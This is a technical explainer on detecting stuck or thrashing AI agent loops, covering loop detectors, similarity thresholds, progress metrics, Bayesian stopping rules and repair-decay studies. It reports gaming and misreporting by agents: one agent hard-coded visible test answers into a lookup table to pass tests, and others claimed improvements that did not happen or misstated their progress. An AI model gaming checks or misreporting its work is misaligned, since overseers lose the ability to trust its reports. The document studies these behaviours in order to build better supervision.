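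According to OpenHands' documentation, an alternating pattern must repeat for six or more cycles before the agent counts as stuck. An older copy of the code checks only the last six steps, or three A-B cycles. That code also compares command results by command and exit code, not output, so an agent that checks on a download four times could count as stuck even if the download had advanced each time. According to the current documentation, the detector compares the content of results, which would avoid this. It also compares the reasoning behind each action, so an agent that repeats a command but explains it differently each time may go undetected.

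OpenClaw allows far more repetition before it intervenes. It has one detector for repeated calls, one for alternation between two calls, and one for tools that check whether something has finished. It warns after 10 repeats, blocks the call after 20 if nothing has changed, and has an overall limit of 30. These checks are off by default. OpenClaw's developers recommend them for smaller models and say that flagship models rarely need them.

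OpenClaw leaves one stricter guard on. When the context window overflows, OpenClaw shortens the conversation and tries again, and an agent that has just lost the early rounds from its context may restart the same loop. If the agent then makes the same call three times with byte-identical results, OpenClaw aborts the run.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an agent that hashes the name and arguments of each tool call with MD5. If any hash appears three times in the last 20 calls, OpenDev first gives a warning and then pauses for the user, though in the paper's pseudocode it pauses immediately. The three calls don't have to be consecutive, and the hash doesn't include the result. Taken literally, this rule would stop an agent that ran the same test command after each of three different edits.

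Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, seems to look only for consecutive repeats. A package that appears to derive from it contains declarations, copyrighted by Google (2025), for a record of the last tool call, a counter of repetitions and a setting for periodic checks by a language model. Gemini CLI first tells the model to step back and stops it only on the second detection, according to a comment in koda_core's *loop_guard.rs*, a detector modelled on Gemini CLI's. According to the same comment, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have no loop detection and "trust the model".

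The table includes two more detectors. The rule for Crush, another open-source terminal agent, is in *loop_detection.go*. DeepEval's *Agent Loop Detection* describes a metric that scores the complete record of a run.

| Detector | What it compares | When it reacts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Action and result | 4 identical pairs, or 3 identical actions with errors |
| OpenClaw | Call and outcome | Warning after 10 repeats, block after 20 |
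| OpenDev (Bui) | Tool name and arguments | 3 identical calls among the last 20 |
| Crush (*loop_detection.go*) | Signature of the tool call | More than 5 repeats in the last 10 steps |
| DeepEval | Tool name and arguments | Lower score from 3 identical calls, lowest from 6 |

The thresholds range from three to twenty. Some of this difference makes sense, because a warning disrupts an agent less than a blocked call does, and a detector that looks at results can reasonably react sooner. But neither OpenHands nor OpenClaw documents a false-alarm rate, and OpenClaw advises users who get false alarms to raise the thresholds. The values are best treated as starting points for a particular agent.

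### Similar but not identical

To detect near-repeats, the supervisor needs a measure of similarity and a threshold. A simple measure is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items that two sets share by the number of distinct items in the two combined. DeepEval applies it to pairs of neighbouring words. "Add a cache to the product page" has six such pairs and "add a cache to the page" has five. They share four of the seven distinct pairs, so the index is 4/7, or 0.57, although the sentences mean much the same.

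DeepEval also uses a measure from Python's standard library that looks for matching stretches of characters. DeepEval takes the higher of the two scores and, by default, flags consecutive outputs that score 0.85 or more. Its documentation gives "I will now search" and "Let me search now" as an example of reordered text that the second measure catches. But only 8 of the 17 characters in each sentence fall in matching stretches, which gives a score of 0.47, so DeepEval would not flag them at the default threshold. The documentation acknowledges that the metric misses outputs that express the same meaning in different words.

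A joint government testing exercise published in January 2026 used a lower threshold, flagging an agent's reasoning as stagnant at 75% textual overlap. A lower threshold catches more rewordings, but it also flags more new steps that the agent happens to describe in phrases it has used before.

Embeddings capture meaning better than shared words do, but they may place opposites such as "add the cache" and "remove the cache" close together because both are about the same thing. A supervisor of the shop's agent has to tell these two corrections apart.

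The choice of versions to compare matters at least as much as the choice of similarity measure. Peitek and colleagues observed that converging work changes less and less, so high similarity between consecutive versions can mean either that a loop is about to finish or that it is stuck. In a cycle of length two, the current version resembles the one from two rounds ago more than the previous one, which is why Wang and colleagues measured similarity at a distance of two rounds. A supervisor can calculate both similarities and check whether the two-round similarity is higher. DeepEval compares only consecutive outputs, so it can miss an agent that alternates between two very different explanations.

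Comparing mouse clicks needs a tolerance too, because an agent that keeps clicking the same unresponsive button rarely hits exactly the same pixel. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) describes a detector for desktop agents that treats clicks within a set distance of each other as the same action.

### How often agents repeat themselves

In the government exercise, one model made three or more identical consecutive calls in 12.4% of its samples. Lee and Choi instead counted individual steps that repeated the step before. These made up 32.1% of steps in the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, 29.8% in the 30-billion-parameter version, and 7.1% in OpenCUA-7B, a model trained to operate computers. These shares include harmless repetition, such as scrolling down a long page, and a few runs that got stuck for dozens of steps could account for much of the total.

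Fewer repeats didn't mean more completed tasks. With a limit of 50 steps, OpenCUA-7B completed 27% of the desktop tasks in OSWorld, while the smaller and larger Qwen models completed 33% and 35%. It typically failed by declaring the task done too early, which a repeat detector can't detect.

*A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, by Duan, Shieh and colleagues, reports loop rates of 26.7% for Klear-8B-SFT and 13.7% for Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, two open models working in a terminal. It also reports that agents rarely recover from a loop. In *RADAgent* (2026), which uses open models to run genetics software, the repeat detector fired 14 times in 6 sessions.

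All the models named in these studies are small enough to run on local hardware. OpenClaw's remark about flagship models suggests that exact repetition is less common in stronger models, but it is a developer's judgement without published figures. The studies' percentages can't be ranked against each other because they count different things: runs, steps or alarms.

### A warning before the first repeat

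Duan and colleagues also looked for signs that come before a loop. At each step, a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and from these one can calculate the entropy of its action, a measure of how undecided the model is. If the probabilities of the options are p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Two equally likely options give an entropy of 1 bit. If one has a probability of 99%, the entropy is about 0.08 bits.

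The research note found that the entropy of an agent's actions drifted out of its normal range tens to hundreds of turns before the agent began to repeat itself, as its actions became increasingly predictable. To detect this drift during a run, Duan and colleagues use the Mann–Whitney U test to compare the entropy of recent actions with values from runs that didn't loop. The test ranks all the values together and calculates how likely chance alone would be to separate the two groups so clearly.

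An alarm that comes this early would give a supervisor time to change something before the agent wastes any rounds. But an agent's output is also predictable, and so low in entropy, when the next step is clear or when the agent is working through a long list of similar files. The method also needs the model's word probabilities, which not every commercial provider supplies. For now, it seems most useful to people who run open models themselves and can collect a baseline from their own tasks.

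### False alarms and misses

The most common legitimate repetition is polling, or repeatedly checking whether a slow process has finished. An agent that checks a ten-minute build every 30 seconds makes about 20 identical calls. If the build is still running each time, the results are identical too, so including them in the fingerprint doesn't help distinguish polling from a stuck loop. OpenClaw has a separate detector for known polling tools, and an operator can turn it off without disabling the other detectors. A supervisor could also allow these calls until the build has had a reasonable time to finish.

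Retries after a temporary fault are similar. When a server is overloaded, sending the same request again is the right response, and the third attempt may well succeed. OpenHands' limit of three identical actions with errors allows few such retries.

Lee and Choi use two stages. A lightweight rule compares each proposed action with a window of recent ones, and when it finds a repetition, the agent's own model judges whether the run is stuck. They added the second stage because rules alone risk flagging legitimate repetition. They didn't rely on the model alone because small models often can't judge their own progress, which is also a reason to treat the model's confirmation with caution. If the loop has the resources to run a different model, that model could make the judgement instead.

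Misses are harder to reduce. Some come from the settings, such as a cycle longer than the window or a timestamp left in, and better normalising can fix those. Others happen whatever the settings, because an agent that abandons one approach after another (the "blind strategy switching" described earlier) may never repeat an action, a file or a list of findings. To catch that, the supervisor has to measure whether the work is improving.

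## Measuring progress from one round to the next

An agent may make no progress even if it never repeats itself. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* describes tools that wrote patch after patch for the same fault, each with a renamed variable or a rearranged condition, without fixing it. In another run, on the web framework Django, the agent had identified the right error, but an unrelated setup problem distracted it and it lost track of its task.

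### The number of open findings

The simplest measure of progress is the count of findings used for the shop's three runs. It requires a check that lists each finding separately, and it adds almost no work because the loop already runs the check.

The count gives a misspelt label the same weight as a page that crashes. It can also rise when the work improves. If the product page's code has a syntax error, the check can't load the page and reports one finding. Once the agent fixes the error, the check can time the page and compare the prices, and it may report four findings. Agyekum and Santos had this problem with their configuration files. After the first repair, the number of runs that their security checker could evaluate rose from 2,649 to 3,151, because some files had been invalid until then.

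Turning the count into a percentage makes it less reliable. *Asuka-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that revise their work over several rounds, reports a fix rate, the share of failed items that pass after the next round. An agent that fixes most things right away has few failures left to repair, which can lower its later fix rates even though it is ahead. One agent with a first-round score of 44.3% fixed 66.0% of its failed tasks, a higher share than several agents that had started better. In the shop example, the slow run's fix rate never exceeds 25%, while the thrashing run's is 100% from round 5 onwards because the agent fixes the one open finding each round.

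### Resolved, new and returned findings

A supervisor that keeps the list of findings from each round, and not only its length, can tell these runs apart. Let O(t) be the set of findings open in round t. A finding is resolved in round t if it is in O(t−1) but not in O(t). A finding that opens in round t is either returned or, if it has never been open before, new. The count then follows from

|O(t)| = |O(t−1)| − resolved + new + returned.

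It stays the same whenever the agent resolves as many findings as it opens.

| Round | Slow: open | Slow: resolved | Slow: returned | Thrashing: open | Thrashing: resolved | Thrashing: new | Thrashing: returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | – | – | 6 | – | 6 | – |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
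| 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No finding returns in the slow run. In the thrashing run, one returns in each of rounds 6, 7 and 8, although the count stays at 1. The thrashing run also resolves nine findings to the slow run's three, so a supervisor that counted repairs would wrongly rate the thrashing run higher.

Storing the lists is easy, but deciding whether two findings are the same is hard. Tests have fixed names, but a linter usually gives a rule and a line number, and the line number changes when the agent adds code higher up. A reviewing model may describe the same problem as "prices out of date" in one round and "page doesn't match the database" in the next. The supervisor can give the reviewer its earlier findings and instruct it to reuse their names, although the reviewer may still match them wrongly.

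If the names for failures are too broad, a failure can be counted as having returned when it hasn't. For example, two storage folders might pass an encryption check, and one of them might fail it after a repair. Agyekum and Santos's stricter count excludes such cases. About 76% of the runs that had a regression (a check that had passed and now failed) under the looser count had none under the stricter one. In one group of runs, the odds of a regression under the looser count were 17 times as high for Mistral Large as for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but neither model had any regressions under the stricter count.

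Adding the folder's name to the check's name would separate the two cases. But in 79% of the rounds with a regression, the agent had restructured the file, typically by adding or removing such components, so names are least stable in the rounds where the supervisor needs them to detect a regression.

A regression can also show up as a new finding. If the shop's checkout button worked from the start and breaks in round 5, that finding is new even though the agent caused it, so new findings late in a run deserve attention too. They may be rare with current tools. *Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs* (2026) found that coding tools built around agents usually needed one corrective round and seldom broke anything that had worked. If that holds more widely, findings that keep returning are a stronger warning than they were with the older models that Agyekum and Santos tracked.

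The list also shows which requirements are involved. Agyekum and Santos found that the three checks that flipped most often in their data all concerned access permissions, and they suspect that the models were cycling between versions that each satisfied different checks.

### The best result so far

Many systems save the best version they have produced and report its score. This requires only a score and a saved copy, and it protects good work from a bad later round. But it is a flawed measure of progress because the best score can never fall, even when the agent's work gets worse. In Agyekum and Santos's data, the average pass rate fell from 83.4% in the fourth repair round to 82.6% in the fifth, and a chart of the best results so far would not have shown the drop.

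The time since the last improvement is more informative. At round 8, the slow run had last improved one round earlier and the thrashing run four rounds earlier. At round 6, however, both had last improved two rounds earlier, so the supervisor still has to decide how many rounds without improvement to allow.

### Improving on the check while failing the task

Keeping the version with the highest score is only as good as the check that produces the score. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, tested this on 30 programming tasks, from a parser for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see and run one set of tests, which covered each required feature separately. A second, hidden set combined the same features without adding any requirements. For a database, the visible tests covered joining tables and grouping rows one at a time, and a hidden test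 could require both in a single query. The measure is the gap between the two pass rates,

Δ = s(visible) − s(hidden).

Nearly every agent scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but often far lower on the hidden ones. For Claude Code with Opus 4.6, the gap was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points under all three methods of choosing which version to develop further. Large gaps were more common in large programs. The gap that one run in ten exceeded rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Extra rounds didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

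A rising score can mislead a supervisor. In one run, OpenAI's agent Codex had to write a compiler for the programming language C. It wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the run, it put the visible test programs through an existing compiler, saved the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that looked up the answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search method kept it because its visible score was higher, and on a progress chart that round would look like the best of the run.

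Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, the agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden scores "reward hacking", meaning optimising a measure at the expense of its purpose, but part of it may arise because combining features is hard. When they added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap for the database task fell from 35 points to 9, while the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points.

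A supervisor can borrow the idea by holding back some tests and running them every few rounds. The shop's check could compare only half the prices during the loop. An agent that typed those prices directly into the page would clear the finding but fail when the supervisor tested the other half. This requires writing extra tests, and it works only while the agent never receives the results, because once the supervisor sends them back as corrections, the agent is working towards those tests too.

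### Lines changed and later reverted

Version-control software such as Git records which lines each round adds and removes, so the amount of change is easy to measure. Agyekum and Santos found that rounds with a regression changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for rounds without one. A large edit is therefore a reason to look more closely. Large edits may not themselves cause regressions, since difficult faults may both require larger edits and be harder to fix correctly.

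Their strongest predictor of a regression was the number of checks that appeared, disappeared or changed result in a round. Under the stricter count, this number averaged 11.6 in rounds with a regression and 2.4 in the others. Part of this difference is automatic, because a check that goes from pass to fail counts as a changed result.

For detecting thrashing, the number of changed lines that the agent later undoes is more useful than the total number of changed lines. Suppose the shop's cache takes 20 lines of code. Between rounds 4 and 8, the agent adds it, removes it, adds it again and removes it again. It has changed 80 lines, but the versions in rounds 4 and 8 are identical. Comparing the lines changed with the net difference also works when the agent writes the cache differently each time, in which case the hashes of the versions with the cache don't match.

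Agents also delete their own lines for good reasons, such as removing temporary statements they added to trace a fault or replacing a rough solution with a tidy one. The comparison also misses an agent that keeps adding useless code and never removes any. When work is reverted, the cause may be the correction rather than the agent. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) reports that repeated repairs often made measurable progress when the problem report pointed to an exact location and the edit stayed small. After vague problem reports, the edits spread across files, and later rounds went into undoing their side effects.

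### Distance between successive drafts

A written answer has no failing tests to count, so some systems measure how much its meaning changes from one draft to the next. They turn each draft into an embedding e(t) and compute the cosine distance

d(t) = 1 − cos(e(t), e(t−1)),

which is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. A small embedding model can run on the supervisor's own computer at almost no cost.

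*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) tested whether a loop can stop when this distance becomes small. A writer agent answered questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several texts. A critic agent commented on each draft, and the writer revised it. Both agents received the relevant texts mixed with irrelevant ones. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model served as the writer, the critic, and a judge that scored drafts from 0 to 1 on qualities such as relevance and faithfulness to the texts.

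The main rule stopped the loop when the distance had been below 0.06 for two rounds in a row, with a limit of six rounds. Shrivastava chose these settings on 20 questions and tested them on 60 others. He generated all six drafts for every question once, then applied each stopping rule to the same drafts, so differences between rules couldn't come from chance variation in the drafts. The token figures below exclude the tokens used to measure final quality.

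| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small distance for two rounds | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Critic approves | 6.0 | 0% | 0 |
| Always after three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| First draft only | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| All signals, with a judge every round | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Best-scoring draft, chosen afterwards | 2.73 | +170% | +0.115 |

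The distance rule used 38% fewer tokens than running all six rounds, with about the same quality. Consulting the judge in every round more than doubled token use, even though the loop stopped earlier. Waiting for the critic's approval saved no tokens because every run went to the six-round limit.

These results support stopping early more than they support measuring distance. A plain limit of three rounds saved more tokens than the distance rule, with no visible loss of quality, and the first draft alone scored best. Four-fifths of all the distances were below 0.06, so the rule often had little to distinguish. The questions are also a poor test of whether revision helps, because they have short answers that a model can often get right on the first try. The judge's scores varied so much that Shrivastava could not formally rule out a quality loss of 0.02 for the distance rule.

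The distances shrank on average, but they fell steadily from round to round in only about 5% of runs. The rule therefore requires two small distances, because a large revision may follow just one.

Choosing the best of the six drafts would have raised the score by 0.115. Shrivastava regards finding that draft during the run as the main unsolved problem. The 0.115 gain is probably too high, because the same noisy scores were used to choose the draft and to measure its quality. If all six drafts were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.09, picking the highest-scoring one would raise the score by about 0.11 by chance.

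### Settling without becoming correct

A small distance shows that the work has stopped changing, which can happen even when the answer is wrong. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) had three small models revise their own answers for ten rounds, in 144 runs that covered arithmetic, code, explanations and reflective questions. In the runs without outside information, the average share of characters edited between successive versions fell from 19.3% in the first rounds to 8.7% in the sixth and seventh. On the arithmetic and code tasks, accuracy stayed level or fell slightly.

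In half of the runs, the model received one outside check in round 3, such as a calculation or the verification of a fact. The next version changed 28% more than the version before the check, though it did not necessarily become more accurate. Except at that check, the instructions told the models to improve their answers without adding new information, which probably contributed to the decline in change in the other runs.

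DeVilling proposes a detector that raises an alarm when embedding distance and the share of new three-word phrases, each averaged over three rounds, both fall below about 0.05. He had not yet tested it against runs labelled by hand. The threshold has a large effect. Measured by edits, 9 of 24 GPT-4o-mini runs counted as settled at a threshold of 0.05, but only 4 at 0.02.

A distance rule can also stop a run that is about to succeed. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) ran four models for 12 turns on 50 tasks each in science ideas, code and difficult maths. It measured the distance from the first version and from the previous one, the share of new two- and three-word phrases, and the growth in length.

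In both code and maths, the models soon settled into small changes, but further rounds made the code worse and the maths answers more accurate. Under one prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 passed the tests on 90% of the coding tasks in the first turn, but the pass rates of the strongest models often fell to almost zero by turn 4. With vague prompts, Claude's code grew to more than 40 times its original length while its meaning hardly changed. In maths, most of the new correct solutions appeared between turns 8 and 12. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 6.9% to 40.5% across all prompts, and reached 82% when the prompt asked for more detail on each step. Under that prompt, the share of new phrases in its answers fell to 1%.

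Small changes accompanied failure in code but late success in maths. Growth in length was also a bad sign in code and a good one in maths. Two features of the study limit how far these results apply to agents. After the first turn, each model saw only its previous answer and a short instruction, without the original task, which could explain much of the collapse in code. A Gemini model with access to the reference solutions graded the maths, so the late gains depend on its judgement. Still, a supervisor that stopped after two small distances would have ended many of the maths runs before they improved.

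### Asking a model whether there is progress

The supervisor can also ask a language model whether the work is progressing. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft Research system that does this. One agent, the orchestrator, directs four others that browse the web, read files, write code and run it. At every step the orchestrator fills in a progress ledger by answering five questions: whether the task is complete, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next, and what instruction that agent should get.

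If the orchestrator detects a loop or a lack of progress, it adds one to a stall counter. Work continues while the counter is at 2 or below, which gives the team time to recover from small errors. Once it passes 2, the orchestrator reviews what went wrong, updates its facts and its plan, clears the other agents' memories and starts again.

Later systems keep the ledger but rely less on a single unconstrained judgement. *Magentic-UI* (2025) fills it in for one step of the plan at a time and asks the user to approve any new plan. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), a system for mathematical research, gives every task an identifier, a description, an owner and a status, and uses software to check that they are complete and consistent. The stated purpose is to keep agents from inventing progress in vague language, but an agent can still enter a false status in the right format.

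Asking a model about its progress is easy and works for any task, including those with no tests, but the answer can be unreliable, and its reliability varies with the stage of the work. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had models handle simulated customer-service cases and end each message with a tag for the current stage. The four stages were gathering information, being ready to act, having changed something without finishing, and being finished. The researchers determined the correct tag from the state of the simulated system.

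GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 named their current stage correctly at least 87% of the time before acting and after finishing. In between, they were right at most 12% of the time and usually named a stage they had already left. Apart from putting its tags in the wrong format, GPT-6 Astra was right at every checkpoint in the middle of a task. Once the task was finished, it was right only 48% of the time, and its errors named an earlier stage. Claude Opus 5 also reported too little progress at the end. Some of these errors may come from cases that ended with a transfer to a human, which a model might not classify as finished. Stage also differs somewhat from progress, since an agent can be stuck halfway and still report its stage correctly. Even so, a supervisor that relied on such reports could keep sending finished work back for correction.

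More effort by the judge doesn't always help. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent try to improve a product whose success depended on the behaviour of simulated users, which the agent couldn't observe. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, so its claims gave a supervisor no information about which rounds had helped. In 56% of them, the measured result stayed the same or got worse. A stronger judge then read the complete work, the latest changes and its own earlier verdicts. Of the rounds it accepted, 44% had made the result worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements.

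The same judge accepted no false improvements on a second task, where the work itself contained the evidence of success. Park and Choi conclude that the judge failed on the first task because it couldn't see the necessary evidence. They describe the study as a preliminary pilot, so the percentages are rough, but the distinction is useful in practice. A model can tell from the shop's code whether the page fetches its prices from the database, but somebody has to measure the load time to find out whether the page loads in time.

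## Deciding between slow progress and thrashing under uncertainty

None of these signals is conclusive. A returned finding may be a slip that the agent repairs one round later, and rounds without a gain are normal in slow work. A supervisor can still work out how much weight to give each signal if it knows how often that signal appears in loops that are progressing and in loops that are thrashing.

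### The odds of thrashing

Each round falls into one of three kinds. A return has at least one returned finding. A gain has no returned findings and fewer open findings than before. Any other round is empty. The chances below are invented, but the shop could estimate real ones from its own logs.

| Kind of round | Progressing loop | Thrashing loop | Effect on the odds of thrashing |
|---|---|---|---|
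| Gain | 45% | 5% | divided by 9 |
| Empty | 50% | 60% | multiplied by 1.2 |
| Return | 5% | 35% | multiplied by 7 |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If one loop in ten thrashes, the starting odds of thrashing are 1 to 9, or 0.11. By Bayes' rule, each round multiplies the odds by the number in the last column, which is the chance of that round's result if the loop is thrashing divided by its chance if the loop is progressing. Three empty rounds raise the odds from 0.11 to 0.19, a probability of 16%. A single return raises them from 0.11 to 0.78, a probability of 44%, about as much as eleven empty rounds would.

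How strongly an empty round suggests trouble depends on how slow normal progress is and on the kind of trouble. If progressing loops on a harder task had empty rounds 75% of the time, an empty round would multiply the odds of thrashing by 0.8, which is slight evidence against it. A loop making aimless changes may rarely reopen or close a finding. If 95% of its rounds are empty, each one multiplies the odds of aimless change by 1.9, and three raise a 10% chance to 43%. A supervisor needs separate probabilities for thrashing and aimless change to catch both.

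Multiplying in this way also assumes that rounds are independent once you know which kind of loop you have, and often they aren't. One misread requirement may cause three returns, so the second and third should get less weight than the first.

### When to ask

Suppose a needless interruption costs a person 10 minutes and unnoticed thrashing costs 50. A justified interruption counts as free here, because somebody would have had to sort out the loop anyway. If p is the probability of thrashing, asking costs 10 · (1 − p) minutes on average and carrying on costs 50 · p. Asking is cheaper when

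p > 10 / (10 + 50) = 1/6, or about 17%.

Three empty rounds fall just short of this threshold. A fourth reaches it, bringing the probability to 19%, and so does a single return. So the supervisor's patience window should be four empty rounds or one return. With the same chances, the two-round window in Macedo's sample specification makes sense only if unnoticed thrashing is more than six times as bad as an interruption.

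The threshold of 1 in 6 applies to a supervisor that can decide only once, but most can check again after the next round. Suppose a round takes five minutes. If the loop is thrashing, waiting another round wastes those five minutes and adds a 5% risk that a lucky gain hides the problem, for an expected loss of 7.5 minutes. If the loop is progressing, asking now loses 10 minutes, while waiting loses 5.5 on average because 45% of the time a gain makes the question unnecessary. Waiting therefore loses less time on average while 7.5 · p is less than 4.5 · (1 − p), where p is the probability that the loop is thrashing. This holds up to 37.5%, or up to 50% with two-minute rounds. Four empty rounds would then justify waiting for one more round before asking a human.

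### Early gains and later returns

In the shop's thrashing run, rounds 2 to 4 are gains, round 5 is empty (the agent swaps a slow page for old prices), and rounds 6 to 8 are returns. Multiplying everything together gives odds of

1/9 × (1/9)³ × 1.2 × 7³ = 0.063,

a probability of only 6% after three returns in a row. Counting from round 5 instead gives odds of 46, or 98%. The first calculation assumes that the loop has been either progressing or thrashing the whole time. The run did both in turn, and three early gains outweigh three later returns.

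The simplest remedy is for the supervisor to count only a window of recent rounds. With a window of four rounds, the probability is 42% in round 7 and 98% in round 8. The length is awkward to choose because a long window still includes the early gains, while a short one soon drops a return.

Statisticians have worked on the general problem since the 1940s, when Abraham Wald developed sequential analysis for quality control. An inspector weighs the evidence after every item and stops once there is enough, instead of fixing the number of items beforehand. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) applies the idea to testing language models and describes rules for stopping when a Bayes factor passes a threshold. In the shop example, the Bayes factor is the product of the numbers in the table's last column, without the starting odds.

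Wald's test ends with a verdict of thrashing when the product reaches (1 − β)/α, and with a verdict of progress when it falls to β/(1 − α). Here α is the acceptable chance of calling a progressing loop thrashing, and β is the acceptable chance of calling a thrashing loop progressing. With α at 5% and β at 10%, the limits are 18 and about 0.105. The product reaches the upper limit after two returns in a row, or after sixteen rounds if all of them are empty. In the shop's run, however, the test ends in round 3 with a verdict of progress, three rounds before the first return.

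Change detection assumes that a process may go wrong partway through. In 1954, the British statistician E. S. Page proposed a method that amounts to restarting Wald's test whenever the product falls below 1, so that early progress can't offset later signs of thrashing. For the shop's run, the product stays at 1 until round 4, then rises to 1.2, 8.4 and 59, passing the limit of 18 in round 7. However, a long enough run will inevitably set off a false alarm. With the invented chances, a loop that is progressing normally would set one off after roughly 140 rounds on average.

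A supervisor can do much the same with Bayes' rule by tracking p, the probability that the loop is thrashing. Suppose a progressing loop has a 5% chance of starting to thrash before each round, and a thrashing loop never recovers without help. For each round, the supervisor first raises p to p + 0.05 · (1 − p), then updates it based on what happened in the round.

| Round | What happened | All rounds | Last four rounds | Allowing for a change |
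|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Gain | under 1% | under 1% | 1% |
| 5 | Empty | under 1% | under 1% | 7% |
| 6 | Return | under 1% | 1% | 47% |
| 7 | Return | 1% | 42% | 87% |
| 8 | Return | 6% | 98% | 98% |

With the last method, the loop would ask a human in round 6 with either threshold, 17% or 37.5%. It would not interrupt the slow run, where the probability peaks at 14% after empty rounds 5 and 6. A third empty round would have raised it to 22%.

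### What each further repair brings

Research on repair loops gives some idea of how quickly gains normally shrink. In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) tested four repair tools and a plain chat-style baseline with three low-cost models, Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. The tasks were writing code, writing tests and translating code, with up to ten repairs each. The table shows how much each repair increased the number of completed tasks over the previous step, averaged across the models. OpenCodeInterpreter appears twice because the researchers ran it with and without the tests in its first prompt.

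| Tool | Repair 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 266.7% | 92.2% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| INTERVENOR | 6.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| CASCADE | 14.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LDB | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, with tests | 4.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, without tests | 871.4% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

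Most of the gain came in the first three or four repairs, but a limit of three would still have stopped the baseline too early. Multiplying its average gains from the fourth repair onwards suggests that it completed about a quarter more tasks after ten repairs than after three.

The two OpenCodeInterpreter rows show how much the first repair depends on the first prompt. Without the tests, the prompt didn't fully specify what the code should do, and the first correction supplied the missing information. Kiecker and colleagues conclude that the tool's design and feedback affect the curve more than the model does. They didn't repeat every run, and they warn that larger, newer models may behave differently.

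Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, turned the same pattern into a formula. They assume that the effectiveness of debugging falls exponentially with each attempt t:

E(t) = E₀ · e^(−λt),

where E₀ is the initial effectiveness and λ the rate of decay. The number of attempts until θ percent of the effectiveness has gone is

t = ln(100 / (100 − θ)) / λ,

rounded up. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, has a λ of 0.77, so each attempt is about 46% as effective as the one before, and 80% of the effectiveness has gone by the third. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the 80% point is the second attempt, and for Qwen2.5-Coder it is the fourth.

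Adnan and Kuhn measured 18 models on HumanEval. The curve fitted 14 of them well and three poorly, including a version of GPT-4. The strongest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 93.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and the rest within about two attempts, which left too few points to fit a curve. The good fits also rest on little data, because HumanEval has only 164 tasks. Phi-4 solved 137 of them on the first attempt and 16 more in five repairs. Adnan and Kuhn say that the values need recalibrating for every new set of problems.

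They also used the index to decide when to clear the conversation and start over. Restarting at the 80% point raised the final accuracy of all nine models compared. But they tried only one other restart time, the 50% point, so the result doesn't show that the index is a good way to choose when to restart.

Evidence on stronger models is thinner and less uniform. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), the first repair on HumanEval brought the largest gain for all seven models, including 9.8 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the first two repairs brought most of the benefit. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) gave models five passes at repairing code by their own judgement. Most of the problems they repaired took no more than two passes. In later passes, the models returned to the same places and made similar changes. GPT-5.3 Codex repaired the most problems in two passes, and OpenAI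 has since released stronger models.

In *A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building* (2026), models had to repair software builds that failed on a different type of processor. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-max each gained more from the third round than from the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing from extra rounds when moving software from x86-64 to ARM chips. In the logs, it usually edited files only in the first round and then rechecked them without changing anything. A supervisor that compared file hashes would have detected the lack of changes in the second round.

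Larger jobs can also take more rounds. *Library-Aware Doubles and Iterative Repair for Large Language Model-Generated Unit Tests* (2026) reports a median of two or three rounds for small and medium builds of firmware (the software built into hardware), but a median of up to 9.5 for large ones. A limit that suits small builds would have cut off most of the large ones.

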